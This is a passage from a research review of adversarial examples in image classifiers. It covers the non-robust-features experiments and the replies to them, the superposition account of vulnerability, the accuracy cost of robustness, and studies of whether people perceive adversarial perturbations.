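Ilyas and colleagues built a second kind of dataset to isolate the features that people cannot see. They trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training photograph. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dogs". They then used PGD to alter each photograph, with a perturbation no larger than 0.5, so that the network assigned it the target class, and stored the altered photograph with the target as its label.

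The altered photographs still look like their original classes, so in the next-class version every label looks wrong to people. The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They also did this with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
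|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% and 11%.

In the next-class version, each training image labelled "deer" shows a cat and also contains faint patterns that the first network associates with deer. The new network can fit the label by learning either the visible cat or the faint patterns. If it learns the cat, it will call real cats "deer" and fail the test, but if it learns the patterns, it will recognise real deer, provided that unaltered photographs of deer also contain them. If the patterns had been only a quirk of the first network, learning them would not have helped the new network classify real photographs.

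The two-pixel example works the same way. If we move every image 0.2 towards the other class and swap its label, the images with the new label 1 average about −1 on the first pixel and 0.1 on the second. The best linear classifier for the relabelled images therefore has weights of about −1 and 40. Its weight on the first pixel has the wrong sign for ordinary images, but it still classifies 91% of them correctly.

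The next-class version also shows which signal the network relied on more. On CIFAR-10 test photographs, its prediction matched the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class in the list 16.2% of the time. When the researchers used a robust network to make the perturbations, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small perturbations could not move a robust network's features far towards the target class, so the new network mostly learned from what was visible.

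This account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed to similar weights. If the patterns belong to the data, any network that learns from similar photographs is likely to pick up many of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

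### Replies to the experiments

In August 2019 the journal Distill published six comments on the paper. Several proposed other reasons why a network could learn from such images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered each comment in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, half the images labelled "cat" are dogs, so the feature averages 0 for that label before the perturbation and 0.1 after it. A network could learn from that small difference. Goh found that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. It cannot explain the next-class result, because a dog labelled "cat" only moves from −1 to −0.9, so the visible feature still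 indicates a dog. The lower accuracies in the table are therefore the stronger evidence.

In another comment, Goh observed that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad because it includes the sum of a robust, useful feature, such as the shape of an ear, and a useless one that is easy to disturb. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but replied that such sums could not have produced their results. An attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to associate ear shapes with the wrong classes and do badly on real photographs.

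Eric Wallace's comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one. His experiments showed that networks can also learn from unaltered images if another network supplies the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs. It may well be copying features, but this would not help it classify real photographs unless those features were useful there. In their example, a mediocre network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background. A second network that learns from this label will associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

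### Adversarial examples without predictive features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that teach other networks almost nothing. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, which may include patterns typical of that class. To turn a dog into a plane, for instance, it might make the image slightly bluer. Nakkiran tried to remove this component by using ten more networks, fᵢ, that he had trained on the same task. At each step, the image moves in the direction

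−(∇L(f, x, t) + average of ∇L(fᵢ, x, y))

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. A pattern that all the networks associate with planes would help the first term but hurt the second.

He tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that had not been used in the search. Then he repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations.

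| Perturbation | Fools f | Fools a new network | After training on next-class images: correct label | After training on next-class images: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the network they targeted almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a network trained on the perturbed images learned only the visible objects. An adversarial example can therefore exploit a weakness specific to one network.

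Nakkiran also built a problem that he argued has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its classification of almost every test image. When he stopped after one pass through the training data, the network was robust. As in Tanay and Griffin's similar experiment, the vulnerability came from fitting the noise.

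Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed that many, though not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs from a network would not solve the problem. They also saw Nakkiran's results as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were the ones that contained no useful features for a network to learn.

That is a fair reading, although their original title suggests a stronger claim. Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to avoid predictive features, while standard attacks use them without being designed to. One of his control results does weaken the original paper. Engstrom and colleagues had stressed that networks' answers more often followed the invisible patterns when these conflicted with visible objects. With L∞ perturbations from ordinary PGD, Nakkiran found the reverse, with 40.4% of answers following the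 visible object and 23.7% the invisible patterns. The result evidently depends on the kind of perturbation or network.

### Features under other kinds of training

A pattern that predicts labels might still describe an image poorly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a feature is truly useful only if it also helps networks that learn without labels. The paper compares ordinary training with three methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to different crops or recolourings of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove noise.

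Li and colleagues used Ilyas and colleagues' method to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained a network on each version, then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations and tested it on ordinary photographs. Each score is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy reached when the same kind of training used ordinary photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust features scored 0.88 with ordinary training and 0.86 with diffusion, while non-robust features scored 0.65 and 0.14. On CIFAR-10, the lowest scores across the four kinds of training were 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

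The comparison puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. In the non-robust images, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so training with labels favours detecting the faint pattern instead. A network trained without labels lacks this pressure and may discard the pattern before the linear classifier is applied. The low scores may therefore show only that the faint patterns are a small part of what an image contains.

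Their transfer tests avoid this problem by using networks trained on ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples transferred well between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. The faint patterns a network learns therefore seem to depend on its task as well as the photographs. Networks trained without labels also have patterns of their own. Perturbations made from a contrastive network's features gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive training and 18.7% with ordinary training.

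Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training images of one class so that the network associates it with that class. Both can predict a label without describing the object. But nobody planted the faint patterns in the CIFAR-10 test photographs, so the 2019 experiment still showed that a network that learned these patterns from relabelled images was using something already present in the photographs.

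Li and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from the features of their own robust networks, largely following the 2019 method. They trained new networks on these images and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The new networks reached a robust accuracy of 18.9% for L2 perturbations of 0.5, close to the 21.85% reported in 2019, and about 12% for L∞ perturbations of 4/255. The result also depended heavily on routine training choices. Without random flips and crops of the training images, robust accuracy in the L2 test fell from 19.5% to 8.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 77.8%. Networks that learned from the rebuilt images without labels had almost no robustness. Filtering the data can therefore make networks more robust, but far less than adversarial training does.

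### Readable pictures from robust models

If an ordinary network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a faithful picture of its features should look partly like noise. A robust network relies on fewer of these patterns, so a picture of its features should be more readable. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues had already observed that the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful. Studies led by Santurkar and by Engstrom then used gradient ascent without image priors to produce recognisable images from robust networks.

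In their 2019 experiment with rebuilt images, Ilyas and colleagues started the search from photographs and also ran it from random noise for 10,000 steps. In the runs from noise, the images rebuilt from the robust network's features resembled the original photographs, but those from the ordinary network's features did not. Li and colleagues found the same contrast on Tiny-ImageNet. For both networks, the search tried to match a photograph's activations without an image prior, so the noise in the early visualisations cannot be due to the search method alone.

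The unrecognisable images also contained usable information. A new network trained only on images rebuilt from noise with the ordinary network's features classified 45.6% of real test photographs correctly, over four times the rate of guessing. A network trained on images rebuilt with the robust network's features classified 84.1% correctly. These searches matched activations instead of maximising a class score, so the result does not apply directly to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. But it is good evidence that an image can look like static and still contain patterns that help to classify photographs. An image prior strong enough to remove the static would remove those patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues draw this conclusion about priors in general, and argue that explanations of an ordinary network cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people.

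A mathematical result suggests why robust networks give clearer pictures. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with normal distributions, where ordinary training learns the true variance s of each pixel. Robust training instead learns

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ is smaller when the permitted perturbation is larger. In the two-pixel example, with λ = 10, the variances change from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.12. The classifier's weights, which are also its input gradient, change from (1, 40) to about (0.84, 0.85). The difference between the class averages points along (1, 0.1). The angle between the gradient and this difference falls from 83° to 40°, so a step along the gradient changes an image more like a real change of class would. The general theorem compares only the worst cases for the two kinds of training, and the alignment need not improve for every pair of classes.

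Style transfer, another form of image optimisation, provides similar evidence. It repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by searching for pixels that match the photograph's content and the painting's style, both measured by a network's activations. It fails with an ordinary ResNet, but Reiichiro Nakano showed in one of the Distill comments that it works with a robust one. It also works with VGG and AlexNet, two older designs, although their labels are not much harder to change than an ordinary ResNet's. To explain this, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between the outputs for two photographs. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Style transfer worked when it used these layers and failed when it used only the later, less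 robust ones, whereas in the robust ResNet even the last layer worked.

Robustness does not remove every artefact. Checkerboard patterns appeared in the style transfers from both robust networks and AlexNet. *Feature Visualization* had traced similar patterns to layers that move their filters several pixels at a time, and adversarial training does not change that part of the design.

A clear picture from a robust network cannot show which features the ordinary network used, because the two networks have different weights and rely on different features. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as a prior on the features that a network learns. People still choose the restriction, as they did when earlier researchers restricted the image during the search, but robust training applies it to the network beforehand. A recognisable image also does not show that the network responds to photographs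 in the way the image suggests. Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of activations from photographs and optimised images would be a suitable test, but they ran it on an ordinary Inception-V1.

### The accuracy cost of robustness

Giving up predictive patterns usually lowers accuracy. In the two-pixel example, robust training raises accuracy under attack from 9% to 79% but lowers it on ordinary images from 98.7% to about 86%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' ResNet-50 by about 4.4 percentage points. The loss is not inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also give an example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find it.

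*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unperturbed images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate in the CIFAR-10 ranking for L∞ perturbations of 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate in the ImageNet ranking for perturbations of 4/255. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. Two robust models were each about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

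In Bunzel's comparison of models published up to 2024, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a model with almost the same robust accuracy, 74.97%, and a higher ordinary accuracy, 95.76%. The model is a vision transformer, a design that compares patches across the whole image, and was trained mostly on synthetic images from a diffusion model. Its ordinary accuracy is close to the 95% to 96% that Bunzel lists for ordinary WideResNets, the design that had previously led the ranking. However, those WideResNets were trained without the extra synthetic images, and the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%.

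Even these two models misclassify about a quarter of the test photographs when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels. Robustness on ImageNet is lower, although the permitted changes are half as large. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 73.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 46.7% under attack.

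## Perturbations as interference between overlapping features

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to patterns in the photographs, while another account traces them to how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 units has only 512 perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than 512 features, some must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When directions overlap, changing one feature also slightly changes the readings of others, an effect they call interference. An attacker may be able to make many of these small changes add up.

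### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features along directions 120° apart:

- f₁ = (1, 0)
- f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activations are a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃. The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of these activations with the feature's direction. The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5, so the reading for the first feature is

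a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, their readings are 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most images and they rarely occur together.

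Now suppose the first feature is present and an attacker raises the other two from 0 to 0.1. The first reading falls to 0.9. The other two readings are still negative, so they become zero as before, and only the drop in the first reading reaches the later layers.

The effect can be much larger in a layer that holds many features. Suppose 900 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.02, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, moves the target's reading by 900 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 1.8. The whole perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.6, so applying a perturbation of the same size directly to the target feature would move the reading by only 0.6.

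Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation relies on the same kind of sum, but over pixels instead of features. The superposition account also explains a network's many small, seemingly irrelevant weights as a side effect of storing many features in few units.

It might also explain why random directions looked as meaningful as units in 2013. In a layer with far more features than units, a single unit and a random direction would both overlap with many features, so the images that most excite either could share a theme. This is an interpretation, not a finding of Elhage and colleagues. They do argue that applying a non-linear function to each unit separately encourages features to line up with units, which fits Bau and colleagues' later result that rotating a layer removed most of its concept detectors. The 2013 observation also does not show that AlexNet used superposition, because, as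 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out, units can respond to several unrelated things even when a layer has enough units for all its features.

### Vulnerability and features per unit

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks whose inputs were lists of artificial features instead of pixels. Each network compresses a list x into a smaller layer and then tries to rebuild it:

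x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The researchers varied how often the features were zero. When the features were nearly always nonzero, a network stored only as many as it had units. When the features were zero more often, it stored more of them, along overlapping directions.

The first row of WᵀW shows how the model's output for the first feature depends on each input. The row is (1, 0, 0, …) without superposition and (1, −0.5, −0.5) in the three-feature example, where the extra nonzero entries let an attacker alter that output by changing the other inputs. "Toy Models of Superposition" calculated the most damaging perturbation for each feature, with an L2 size of 10% of the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per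 unit.

The three-feature example shows why this might happen. A perturbation of size 0.1 that lowers only the first feature reduces the first reading by 0.1. A perturbation of the same size that lowers the first feature by 0.082 and raises each of the others by 0.041 reduces that reading by 0.122. When directions are evenly spread, the largest possible shift grows with the square root of the number of features per unit.

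More training data would not necessarily remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best way to store sparse features even with unlimited data. This gives the superposition explanation an advantage over those based on overfitting, which the evidence on transfer counts against. Still, Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition in their small networks, but eliminating it required training with perturbations 80% as large as the input.

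### Toy models and robust ImageNet networks

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested whether the effect runs in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, varying the share of features present in each input from 100% down to 10%. Networks trained on sparser features stored more of them, and their output was easier to damage. With the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per unit and vulnerability was about 0.99.

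They then trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per unit at the same level of sparsity and were harder to attack. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed sparsity in one experiment and the training method in the other. The first experiment is slightly confounded, because sparser features also change the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparse networks look less vulnerable, so it cannot explain the trend. Vulnerability also dipped when features lay in exactly opposite pairs, and the robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their number of features per unit. Vulnerability therefore depends on the arrangement of the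 features as well as their number.

For photographs, they used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either without adversarial training or with adversarial perturbations of L2 size 1, 3 or 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct its activations from 8, 16 or 32 components at a time. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but a robust network's activations may be simpler for another reason, such as varying along fewer directions.

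They also counted the autoencoder's active components. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary photographs to 351 for images perturbed by PGD, but only to 128 for those perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. An attack that works through many overlapping features should activate more components, but so might any unusual image, and the researchers give no count for random noise of the same size.

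In their account, perturbations look like noise because the attacker changes many features whose only connection to the target is an overlapping direction. They also list transfer among the phenomena that superposition can explain, but they did not test this explanation.

### When robust networks store more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly the activity is shared among the components. If component i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the number of effective features is

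F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Three components with equal shares give F = 3, while shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give about 2.8. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

The researchers trained networks of several designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the number of effective features up to twofold in tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers rose up to fourfold.

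These results show that fewer features per unit does not always mean more robustness. They may be compatible with the ImageNet result, because telling 1,000 classes apart is demanding for a ResNet18, and Bereska and colleagues also found reductions when the task was hard for the size of the network. A defender of the superposition account could reply that robust networks store more features in a safer arrangement. That would fit the toy results, but it would make the account harder to test until someone can measure the arrangement in a real network. Bereska and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

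Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the toy experiment of Gorton and Lewis and again found that adversarial training reduced superposition. The repetition is limited because Elimadi chose four levels of sparsity at which robust networks were already known to drop more features. In a second experiment, Elimadi tried to connect the result with non-robust features by making 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of the four levels.

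The experiment's design makes this outcome likely, because the perturbations were 10% as large as the average input, or roughly 1, which is enough to change a weak feature by several times its maximum value. The experiment still shows how the two accounts could fit together, because a network that drops fragile features has fewer features to store.

### Interference between classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify their inputs instead of reconstructing them in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their toy task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This let them check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or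 only the network's answer.

The network compresses the evidence for k classes into m units with a matrix W, then calculates each class score from a list of weights w. The perturbation that most helps a wrong class t to overtake the right class s is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Suppose a network represents four classes in two units, with directions pointing right, up, left and down. The score of the first class is its own evidence minus that of the third, and the score of the second is its own evidence minus that of the fourth. With evidence of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the first class wins by 0.5 to 0.4. According to the formula, the attacker should lower the first and fourth values and raise the second and third. Changing each by 0.03 gives 0.57, 0.53, 0.13 and 0.07. The first class still has the most evidence, but the second now wins by 0.46 to 0.44.

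Some overlaps do not cause such errors. When the directions for three classes are 120° apart, each class's score is 1.5 times its own evidence minus half the total evidence, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score.

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare the perturbations predicted by the formula with those found by PGD. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with 0 for random directions. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, objects that the formula does not by itself show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so it also holds for a network without overlap.

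Changing the number of units or classes gives stronger, causal evidence that superposition can be enough to create adversarial examples. When the network had as many units as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. With the number of units fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes rose. An independent replication in 2026 reproduced the main toy results, although some of its accuracy figures differed.

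The researchers also tested transfer directly by changing which kinds of evidence tended to occur together in the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes came in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating a whole arrangement makes no difference, because the formula depends only on the angles between directions.

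For photographs, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. If an attack changes the classification from "truck" to "car", the angles between the class weights predict how the other scores should change, such as "ship" rising and "horse" falling. The researchers correlated these predictions with the measured effects of the pixel changes, leaving out the two classes in the attack.

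| Units per class in the narrow layer | CIFAR-10: correlation | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: correlation | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.48 | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.42 | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.34 | 70.2% |

The researchers controlled the width, but the table measures the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. A high correlation is also partly a consequence of using so few units. With 0.2 units per class, all ten CIFAR-10 scores depend on two numbers, so a perturbation that raises "car" above "truck" can affect the other eight in only a few ways. For photographs, the link between superposition and vulnerability therefore remains correlational.

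A narrow layer was not necessary. In transformers without one, stronger weight decay reduced the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

On this account, perturbations look arbitrary because they combine features in ways that natural images do not. Their pattern makes sense only when compared with the angles between the network's feature directions.

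### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Non-robust features and superposition can each produce adversarial examples without the other. The two-pixel classifier in the previous section had no hidden layer, and so no superposition, but it was still easy to fool. The inputs in Stevinson and colleagues' toy task contain no faint patterns that only a network could use, but a narrow layer is enough to make the network vulnerable. They argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the label.

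The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. But in the version where every cat is labelled "deer", those combinations would have to outweigh the visible cat. Faint patterns that the perturbed images share with real deer explain the result more directly.

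The accounts lead to different predictions for a network that has room for all its features. If non-robust features are the main cause, the network will still learn the faint patterns in ordinary training and will be easy to fool. If superposition is the main cause, the network will be hard to fool even without adversarial training. Researchers could test this by training networks on the same photographs, limiting the overlap between features to different degrees, and comparing networks that are equally accurate on unaltered images. Bereska and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind that restricts superposition by changing the network's design. Widening the layers alone might not be enough, because a network could use the extra units to store more features.

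The reverse test would train networks on the CIFAR-10 images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt from a robust network's features. These images contain few of the faint, non-robust features. If networks with narrower layers were easier to fool but just as accurate on ordinary images, non-robust features would be an unlikely cause.

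## Experiments on what people see in adversarial images

Non-robust features and superposition are both meant to explain why networks respond to changes that make no difference to people. The early papers relied mostly on inspection for the human side of this contrast: researchers looked at their own images and called the perturbations imperceptible or the fooling images unrecognisable. Later experiments tested people, and their results bear on three separate claims:

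- Detection: people can tell the altered image from the original.
- Bias: the alteration pushes people's answers towards the network's wrong label.
- Shared perception: people see the object that the network's label names.

Someone can notice a scratch on a photograph of a cat without becoming more likely to call it a dog. A change could also bias people who do not notice it. Evidence that people notice a change is therefore not automatically evidence that it biases them, or vice versa.

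### Whether people notice the change

Guo and colleagues tested detection directly in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). They showed 50 people two images at a time and gave them up to ten seconds to say whether the images were completely identical.

In an earlier study, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read altered digits. They showed 349 people three handwritten digits each, in original or altered form, and people could still read the great majority of the altered ones. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, quote the study's conclusion that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". But the experiment shows only that people still recognised the digits. Someone can read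 a 4 while seeing stray marks around it, and the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels, or about 110 of the 784 in an MNIST image.

How visible a perturbation is also depends on the network under attack. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network. By contrast, Zhou and Firestone say that the perturbation in images like the panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" is often too small to change any pixel on a monitor, in which case nobody could see it.

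### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial perturbations bias people's judgements of images. Nobody can calculate an input gradient for a human brain, so they relied on transfer. They optimised each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, hoping that a perturbation that fooled all of them would also affect people. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does.

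The 38 participants chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which made small changes in accuracy easier to measure. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Elsayed and colleagues chose this size to be noticeable, so the experiment did not test imperceptible changes.

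As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping keeps the perturbation's overall strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the labels of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%.

Most participants were less accurate with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. The average difference was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, but borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. It reports that errors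 increased by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

An aligned perturbation might cause more errors by hiding an important part of the animal rather than by biasing people toward the attacker's class, so Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which both answers were wrong. A participant might see an airplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". The perturbations were slightly larger in these trials, at 40. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time. Hiding part of an airplane would not explain why people preferred "dog" to "cat", so this is good evidence of bias. When the researchers grouped the answers by speed, the effect was significant only for the faster ones.

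With enough time, people generally still recognised the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time for the cat and dog task and found that they made errors 13.5% of the time with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers accept that obscured details may explain part of the effect when images were shown briefly.

### Small perturbations and unlimited viewing

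In three further experiments, with about 390 people in each, Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, closer to those in ordinary attacks. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, then chose the one that looked more like a given class. Because both versions show the same object, recognising the object does not help participants choose.

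| The two versions | Example of the question | Share choosing as the networks predict (95% interval) | Possible alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | Which is more like a cat? | 53–55% | One version may just be sharper |
| Another object made more cat-like, and the same perturbation mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 55–57% | One perturbation may be more visible |
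| Another object made more cat-like and more truck-like | Which is more like a cat? (or a truck?) | 55–57% | People may interpret such an odd question differently |

The comparison between two wrong classes is the most convincing. People saw the same pair of images for both questions but tended to give opposite answers, so they cannot simply have been choosing the sharper or more distorted version.

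The bias was reliable even with changes of 2 grey levels, but very weak. In the cat-or-truck type of experiment, people chose as predicted on 52% of trials at this size, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If both chose at random whenever the perturbation had no effect, the perturbation decided about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. People's inattention may explain a little of the gap. People's bias on individual images also correlated only weakly with such a network's, at 0.13 to 0.29 in the three experiments.

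When people named the object in a single altered photograph, they made few errors, even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. The perturbations therefore biased people without usually making them misidentify the object as the network did. This bias qualifies Ilyas and colleagues' claim that networks use patterns that mean nothing to people, because people evidently pick up some of the information in a perturbation.

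Veerabadran and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network, the kind of design used in vision transformers. Both were about 86% accurate on ImageNet. When 396 people saw a perturbation from each network side by side, they judged the self-attention version more like the target class about 61% of the time. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges. But the bias measured separately for each network was 52.5% for self-attention and 51.5% for the convolutional network, with no reliable difference. The side-by-side result may partly reflect how visible the edges were.

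### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could work out why a network had given an image its label. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants in total. In most of them, they told people that a machine had named each image and asked them to guess its answer. The images stayed on the screen until people responded. In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the evolved pattern images that Nguyen and colleagues had used to fool AlexNet. The participants chose AlexNet's label over a random one 74% of the time.

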